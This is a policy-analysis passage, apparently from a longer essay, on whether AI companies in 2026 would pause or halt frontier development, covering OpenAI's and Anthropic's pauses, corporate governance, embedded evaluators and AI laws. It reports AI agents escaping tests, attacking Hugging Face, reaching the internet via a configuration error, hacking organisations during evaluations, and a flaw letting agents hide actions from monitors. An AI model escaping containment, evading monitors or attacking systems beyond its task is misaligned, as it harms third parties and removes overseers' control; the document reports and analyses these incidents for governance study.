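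None of these was a full pause or a halt. OpenAI's September pause came closest, because it had no set end date and covered both training and internal use, but it applied only to the company's most capable models.

### Withheld models

Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. He was answering a critic by listing nine decisions he considered commercially costly, so he had a reason to emphasize the loss. His claim is still plausible, because Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for four months while its rivals were only a few months behind.

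The delay gave defenders a head start but only postponed the danger. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April. In October, about eight months after it first had a model of this kind, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

In February, Anthropic also dropped its old promise to pause, just as it began the longest delay in the table with a known start and end. A weaker written commitment does not necessarily mean that a company has become less willing to hold back a release, although holding back a release is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause Anthropic had promised.

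Meta's case is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, but he gave no dates. He mentioned the delay while arguing that companies can act responsibly without an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent.

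He thinks companies have commercial reasons to be careful. People won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and a company may have to pay for the harm its models cause. Those are good reasons to delay a faulty product, but only if customers would notice the fault or courts could punish the company for it. A scheming AI might satisfy every customer until it was too late, and no one could sue the company after human extinction.

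OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which shows that staff can influence a release. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU. Holding the model back was probably a smaller sacrifice than withholding Mythos, because OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It later allowed them to run code again under tighter restrictions. Limits on internal use don't fit any step on the ladder of restraint, but they matter because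 a model can cause harm inside the company as well as after release.

In a separate warning on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios also reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that a White House official confirmed the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. This is one of the few outside confirmations for any of the cases, although the official confirmed only what OpenAI planned.

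On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that product work, most deployment and most research continued. The largest run started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

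Astra was also a test of OpenAI's written promise to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level for cyberattacks. On 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, because by then it had decided which safeguards it considered adequate. But it never stopped all work on Astra, and the case shows how briefly a company may stop if it also sets the conditions for restarting.

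OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so anyone relying on its public statements would probably have thought for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

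During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

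That is a low bar for a company that had paused until it could present a safety argument. A more capable agent might find a route that is hard to exploit, and repairing known flaws doesn't show that no serious ones remain. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported on 22 October.

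### Anthropic's summer pause

OpenAI's August pause briefly reversed its and Anthropic's usual roles. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Yet on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Earlier that summer, it had found that Claude had hacked three organizations during tests. The disclosure is compatible with Anthropic's public statement that a pause was unnecessary, because it stopped particular exercises and not work on a whole model. But for part of August, it was probably telling the public this while some of its own training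 was on hold.

### The announcement of 30 November

Anthropic's next stop was more deliberate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He gave this decision, not an incident, as the reason for delaying pretraining.

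If so, this case resembles a halt over existential risk in that Anthropic stopped because it judged its preparations inadequate. A company facing such a risk can't wait for a failure, whereas OpenAI's training pauses all followed a security failure or an alarming test result. However, Amodei did not say in that passage how Anthropic would measure the new standard, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has met the standard by January.

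Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it could still use its computing power for other work. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that this would be such a serious deception that somebody would probably blow the whistle. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The start date probably moved, but nobody outside the company knows whether pretraining would have started on time without the new standard.

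Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights, according to Scripps News. The transfers could matter more than the delay, because if the staff stay in their new jobs, they will still be doing safety work after pretraining resumes, and fewer people at the company will be making models more capable. Amodei doesn't seem to have said how many people moved or for how long.

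Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause has had little visible effect so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and updated its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. The pause will cost Anthropic more if it is still in place when a better model would otherwise have been ready to sell.

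### How much the 14-day wait slows research

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and only to research that would make future models more capable. Safety work with the new model can begin immediately. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company treats the rule as an experiment.

Since researchers can still use the older models, the real delay depends on how much faster the new model would have made them. If it would have increased the speed of research by a fraction g, then:

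delay = 14 × g ÷ (1 + g) days

Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster, so g is 0.2. Over the 14 days, the company misses out on extra work that would have taken 2.8 days at the old speed. It can make this up in 2.3 days at the new speed. The same formula works for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require:

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
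|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore delays Anthropic only slightly now, but would delay it more as AI did more of the research. That is useful in a speed limit, because it slows progress most when progress might otherwise accelerate out of control. But Anthropic would also be most tempted to drop the rule at that point, when the rule was most needed. Its willingness to lose a few days now is little evidence of whether it would still wait then.

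The company must also decide what counts as safety work. A new model that improved the software for monitoring training might also make the training run better. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone checks the 14 days or records which projects used the new model.

### What Google did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which appears to be a repost of another site's article. Google says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI.

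After questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause comparable to those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September put little visible pressure on Google to stop, which is some evidence against the hope that a pause by one company will lead others to follow. But those pauses were short and partial, so they were a much weaker signal than a company giving up its place at the frontier. The Gemini releases aren't evidence of how Google will respond to Anthropic's latest delay, because they all came before Amodei announced it.

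### Did an estimate of existential risk cause any of them?

None of the companies said it had stopped because its estimate of existential risk was too high. OpenAI acted on a capability threshold, two security failures and its researchers' concerns about a model's behavior. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability and later delayed pretraining to meet its own higher standard. Zuckerberg cited safety and security in general terms.

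Hubinger and Altman both made their statements about a 10% risk in September, the same month Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI began releasing Astra. Neither company was necessarily inconsistent, since Hubinger's estimate was not about current models and Altman didn't say he thought the actual risk was 10%. Still, neither statement seems to have led to a stop by itself.

Companies can act on a security failure more easily than on an estimate of existential risk. A security failure has a date, a cause and usually a repair, so managers know which work to stop and what would let them restart it. They can't trace a 10% risk estimate to a configuration error and fix it. People can also dispute the estimate indefinitely, whereas OpenAI could hardly dispute that its agents had reached Hugging Face.

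The incidents may still have influenced how leaders think about existential risk, because agents that escape from a test and hide from their monitors behave somewhat as a more dangerous AI would. When Altman explained the August measures, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This rule reflects a concern about losing control, but it compares capabilities with safeguards. A company following it could restart once its safeguards had improved, even if the cumulative risk remained far above Greenblatt's 0.25%.

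### Were the costs real?

One reading of these cases is that companies have begun to accept financial losses and delays for safety. Anthropic gave up months of general sales of Mythos, and OpenAI said in August that its stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company waited for an agreement. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September he also decided against listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety.

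This view has some independent support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost. But he also thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. A decision that a company had to make for legal, political or technical reasons is weaker evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices.

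Another reading is that the stops were short and required little sacrifice, and that the companies judged their own success. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 18% of the roughly 140 days between the Hugging Face attack and the end of November, and some of its training continued for part of that time. The pauses fit well with Greenblatt's January 2025 prediction that even careful companies would delay only briefly.

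How much ground a company loses through a delay also depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. A reader of the LessWrong post estimated that OpenAI's safety problems in the fall had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. If this is right, Anthropic may lose little ground to OpenAI, although it could still lose ground to Google.

On the other hand, a week of delay may set Anthropic back further than it used to. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would lose as much improvement as 12 weeks would have then. The real loss is smaller because only pretraining has stopped. The faster pace also makes preparation harder for safety staff, unless AI speeds up their work too, because they get six weeks to prepare for a model that may represent twice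 as much progress as six weeks used to produce.

Some of the work done during the pauses also helps the companies commercially. Better security for model weights protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from theft, and an agent that doesn't attack other companies is easier to sell. A company would pay for some of this work even if it didn't care about extinction.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to cost the company much. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes. Investors had also known about the delay since October. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's safety warnings often come close to a product launch or a financial event, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic now releases products so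 often that almost any announcement would fall close to a launch.

The evidence that the companies judged themselves is stronger than the evidence that the stops were cheap. OpenAI decided when it was safe to restart after each of its training pauses, and Anthropic will make the same decision in January. Nobody outside the companies has enough information to calculate what the stops cost. The Mythos delay was probably expensive, but the 14-day wait probably isn't, so the two shouldn't be counted as the same kind of sacrifice.

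Anthropic's decision in January should provide better evidence. If it extends the delay while competitors release stronger models, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage that it didn't plan for. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because six weeks may have been enough or Anthropic may have lowered its standard.

### From weeks to years

A three-year halt would last 26 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay and about 100 times as long as OpenAI's September pause. The harm to the company would probably grow by an even larger factor, because a company that lost its place at the frontier would probably also lose many of its customers and researchers, and might not have enough money to restart.

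The short stops are some evidence of willingness to halt. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a company would stop for years if the risk stayed high. A company willing to do that would surely make short stops too. If an unwilling company would also make them 80% of the time, because they protect its products and reputation, then seeing them raises the observer's estimate only to about 12%. If short stops hurt the company so much that an unwilling one would make them just 40% of the time, the estimate rises to about 22%. These figures are invented to illustrate that short stops are stronger evidence when they really hurt the company, but that even then a long halt remains unlikely for someone who began with a low estimate.

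The cases are more useful for predicting how companies will respond to another security failure. If OpenAI's agents escape again, the company will probably stop the training involved for days or weeks, continue most of its other work, and restart the training after making repairs. It may not tell the public about the restart until later. A company may also withhold a finished model if its own researchers object strongly enough, or if the model is obviously capable of harm that better safeguards could contain.

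These eight cases can't show what a company would do if its attempts to reduce a danger kept failing. In every case that has ended, the company believed it had found an adequate solution, and in the others it seems to expect one. It would be wrong to count the cases as refusals to halt, since none of these companies has said that it faced a danger it could not reduce. Similarly, an airline that grounds an aircraft for repairs shows that it takes some faults seriously, but not that it would close down if it couldn't make any of its aircraft safe.

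Short pauses could make a longer one easier to carry out, because a company learns which systems it has to shut off, which safety work can continue, and how to explain the delay to staff and investors. But a series of successful restarts could convince its leaders that every safety problem can be fixed in a few weeks. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Each pause that ends with a repair that seems to work makes that conclusion harder to reach.

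## Finding who could make a halt hold

In every pause so far, the company that stopped also decided when to restart. A halt lasting years would be more secure if someone else could order it, verify it and prevent the company from ending it early. Boards, shareholders, employees, outside evaluators, courts and governments each have some power over a frontier developer. Most can influence a release or punish a broken rule, but very few can stop a training run.

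### Anthropic's founders, board and Trust

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the investors who bought them got little say in how the company is run. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so while all seven remain, any four can outvote the other shareholders.

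The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. To force a halt, the Trust would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the board would then have to either order Amodei to stop or replace him.

The founders might be able to prevent this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees can vote on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the founders opposed a halt, the Trust would probably need the support of a good part of the staff.

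The Trust may also be reluctant to try. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a leader in global health, and Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's own safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither works in AI research, so they would depend heavily on staff or outside experts to judge how dangerous a model was.

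Anthropic's structure would protect a halt the founders wanted better than it would impose one they opposed. Investors could not vote the founders out for stopping, but if the founders wanted to continue, the Trust would have to use powers against them that it has never used in public.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore choose a costly halt without having to show that it would profit shareholders. In a draft filing, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits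 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

But a duty to balance interests doesn't give safety priority. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Anthropic's directors could argue that continuing development serves humanity because a less careful company would otherwise lead. That argument may be wrong, but a court would probably find that a person of sound judgment could accept it.

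Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, $2 million is about 1/750,000 of the company, so a small group of worried investors could own enough to sue. The rest of the public would bear the same risk from Anthropic's AI but has no right to sue under this part of the law.

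### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that new models arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Tech Trenches reports that the company also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic mentioned its decision to delay pretraining in the same part of the filing.

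These warnings make a halt legally easier. Shareholders who lose money after a company stops for safety often claim that its managers misled them, and Anthropic can now reply that it warned them this might happen.

The business plan in Anthropic's filing makes a halt harder. Mowshowitz reports that the plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also reads the company as saying that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic did delay one training run without waiting for its rivals, so the filing may understate its willingness to pause on its own for a few weeks.

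The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, found in an earlier draft that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at about $800 billion. During a halt, Anthropic could use some of this computing power to serve customers and do safety research, but it would still have to pay for the rest.

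Anthropic gave investors no figure for its spending on safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the company had separately reported using about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. The company reorganized in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

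Under the terms in the Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to weigh those profits. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires building it.

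The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are outside the management, can require changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as an observer, not a member. However, the terms cover only the release of models and AI systems, so the committee would have weaker authority to stop a training run. When the arrangement began, nearly all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, which makes it less likely that one board would overrule the other.

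The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to these terms, and could go to court if it ignored the committee. OpenAI must also notify them before making major changes to its governance. But they did not reserve a right to decide for themselves that a model is too dangerous to train.

A board can have the formal authority to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it, as OpenAI's nonprofit board found when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable stakes in the company. A board that ordered a long halt would threaten far more money than OpenAI's board did by dismissing Altman.

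### What employees can do

The employees who helped restore Altman could use the same power to support a halt. A frontier developer can't train a new model if enough of its researchers refuse to work on it, and competitors would be glad to hire those who refuse. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei adopted two months later for his own proposal. Such a letter isn't binding, and is useful mainly because it shows worried employees how many of their colleagues agree.

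Staff also have money at stake, which may be why so many backed Altman. Shares held by Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would lose value if the company stopped for years. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, but even they may want those charities to receive as much as possible. Researchers have helped to stop a single release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have not yet stopped a company's main research program.

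### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, Anthropic's evaluators don't work for an authority that can issue orders.

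METR's investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October best shows what such access can achieve. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the investigation began before Amodei's promise and is separate from the embedded program. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for future models.

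METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the estimate was very uncertain and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish account of the report. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

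According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the outside group METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. The public could not have found this alone. The difference was partly due to unreleased models, which were improving faster than the released ones suggested.

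The investigation may also have influenced Anthropic. METR published its report on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, so the announcement might have come anyway.

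### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

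McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair concern, and it makes any public decision about a halt harder, because the best evidence that AI research is accelerating may also help developers speed it up. A government agency could examine such evidence in confidence, but newspapers and rival companies can't.

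Earlier access produced fewer problems of this kind. METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. That assessment dealt with the danger of AI agents acting on their own inside the companies, and redactions may increase as evaluators get closer to the methods that give a company its lead.

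The embedded program has narrower redaction rules. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. They will not see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories defined in advance. Anthropic has also contacted other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and will give them different levels of access.

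Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full "employee-like" access they promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. The terms give some support to this view, since many Anthropic researchers must know the architecture of the models they work on. The gap may not matter much for most safety questions, but it would if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because the evaluators might see that monitoring had worsened without learning why.

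METR could not enforce a halt, even with perfect access. It doesn't take payment for its evaluations, which helps its independence, but it relies on companies for access. If Anthropic restarted training during a promised halt, embedded evaluators could probably detect it and tell the public, but someone else would have to make the company stop again.

### Laws already in force

Governments can give a regulator the job of enforcing a halt, but most AI laws so far require companies to publish information and do not set a limit on risk.

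| Rule | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? | Largest penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
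| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | No | None | Companies signed on 29 September 2026 |

The EU AI Act goes furthest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. A company could respond by keeping the model out of Europe while continuing to train and use it in California.

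The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, does cover training. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is also the weakness of the Seoul commitments, although the Commission can question a company about how it applied those criteria.

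California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published policy. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the bill also included whistleblower protections, which could help employees reveal that a company had secretly resumed work. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason within 30 days. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. Breaking its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not automatically break the law.

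New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban from the final law, so neither of these two state laws includes a power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Illinois has also enacted safeguards, in SB 315.

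The fines are too small to make a frontier developer stop. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so it takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes. The EU bases its fine on the previous year's turnover, which favors a fast-growing company. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion is $138 million, or about 18 hours of its recent revenue. Losing the European market would hurt far more than the fine.

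The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds no penalty. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could still make a halt slightly easier to verify if the companies give their auditors real access.

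### Two older powers that can stop a company

The strongest government action so far came from US export controls, not from any of these laws. Because of those controls, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that they were the company's most advanced models at the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

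So the federal government can already make a frontier developer withdraw a product almost overnight. The June action affected access to finished models but did not stop training. Mowshowitz thinks the government handled it badly and damaged relations with allies who relied on the technology. When officials improvise such a power, they can also use it against the wrong company or in a political dispute. Four months earlier, the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon.

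Courts could go further. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a judge to forbid further testing of advanced AI models until there are adequate safeguards. They also want the court to forbid the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement until the company can ensure that such models will be aligned with human values. Such an order would come very close to a halt, but the states have only asked for it, and judges are usually reluctant to shut down a large part of a business before a trial.

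### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's draft bill

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development across the whole frontier. Six weeks earlier, Politico had reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a much weaker draft bill.

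| | Amodei's principles, November | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A government agency | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What justifies blocking | The model crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
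| Speed limit | 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next | None |
| State laws | Mostly free to go further | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

Under the draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies periodically. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. The companies could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the pay didn't depend on the result. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

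Critics mostly attacked the level of harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The threshold of 50 deaths is hardly an obstacle for existential risk, which involves far more deaths. The word "imminent" is a much bigger problem. If Hubinger is right that there is a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill everyone within a decade, there may still be no single model that poses an imminent danger until it is too late to stop it. The threshold works for a model that is about to help someone release a virus, but it does little about a series of training runs that each make the next system harder to control.

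The draft would also make the judge's decision harder. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says the government would have to show in detail that no milder measure would work, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin concludes that the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. He reads one provision as stopping states from suspending a model to protect their own citizens. If he is right, the draft could rule out the kind of order the eight states are seeking against OpenAI.

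Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favorable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had. But he considered it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He also thought there was a respectable reason for the draft's weaker emergency powers, because a president who disliked a company could abuse stronger ones. The June suspension had given Anthropic grounds to worry about this.

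Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas about pacing were still too new to put into legal language. He said the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. The company would also revise the section on state laws and was studying how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. Cimino pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Even Mowshowitz called this a big improvement over earlier proposals.

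Amodei's later essay may reflect those revisions, but the proposed speed limit still has no bill text, sponsor or committee, as Tech Trenches notes. Until there is a bill, the October draft is better evidence of what Anthropic would accept from Congress.

### Which arrangement would bind a company that wanted to continue?

Suppose a developer's staff estimate that its next system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and its leaders want to train it anyway. Embedded evaluators could warn the public. California could fine the company if it broke its published framework, but the company might revise the framework first. The EU could keep the finished model out of Europe. At OpenAI, the foundation's committee could refuse to release it. None of these actions would prevent the company from completing the training run and using the system internally, including to build a more capable one.

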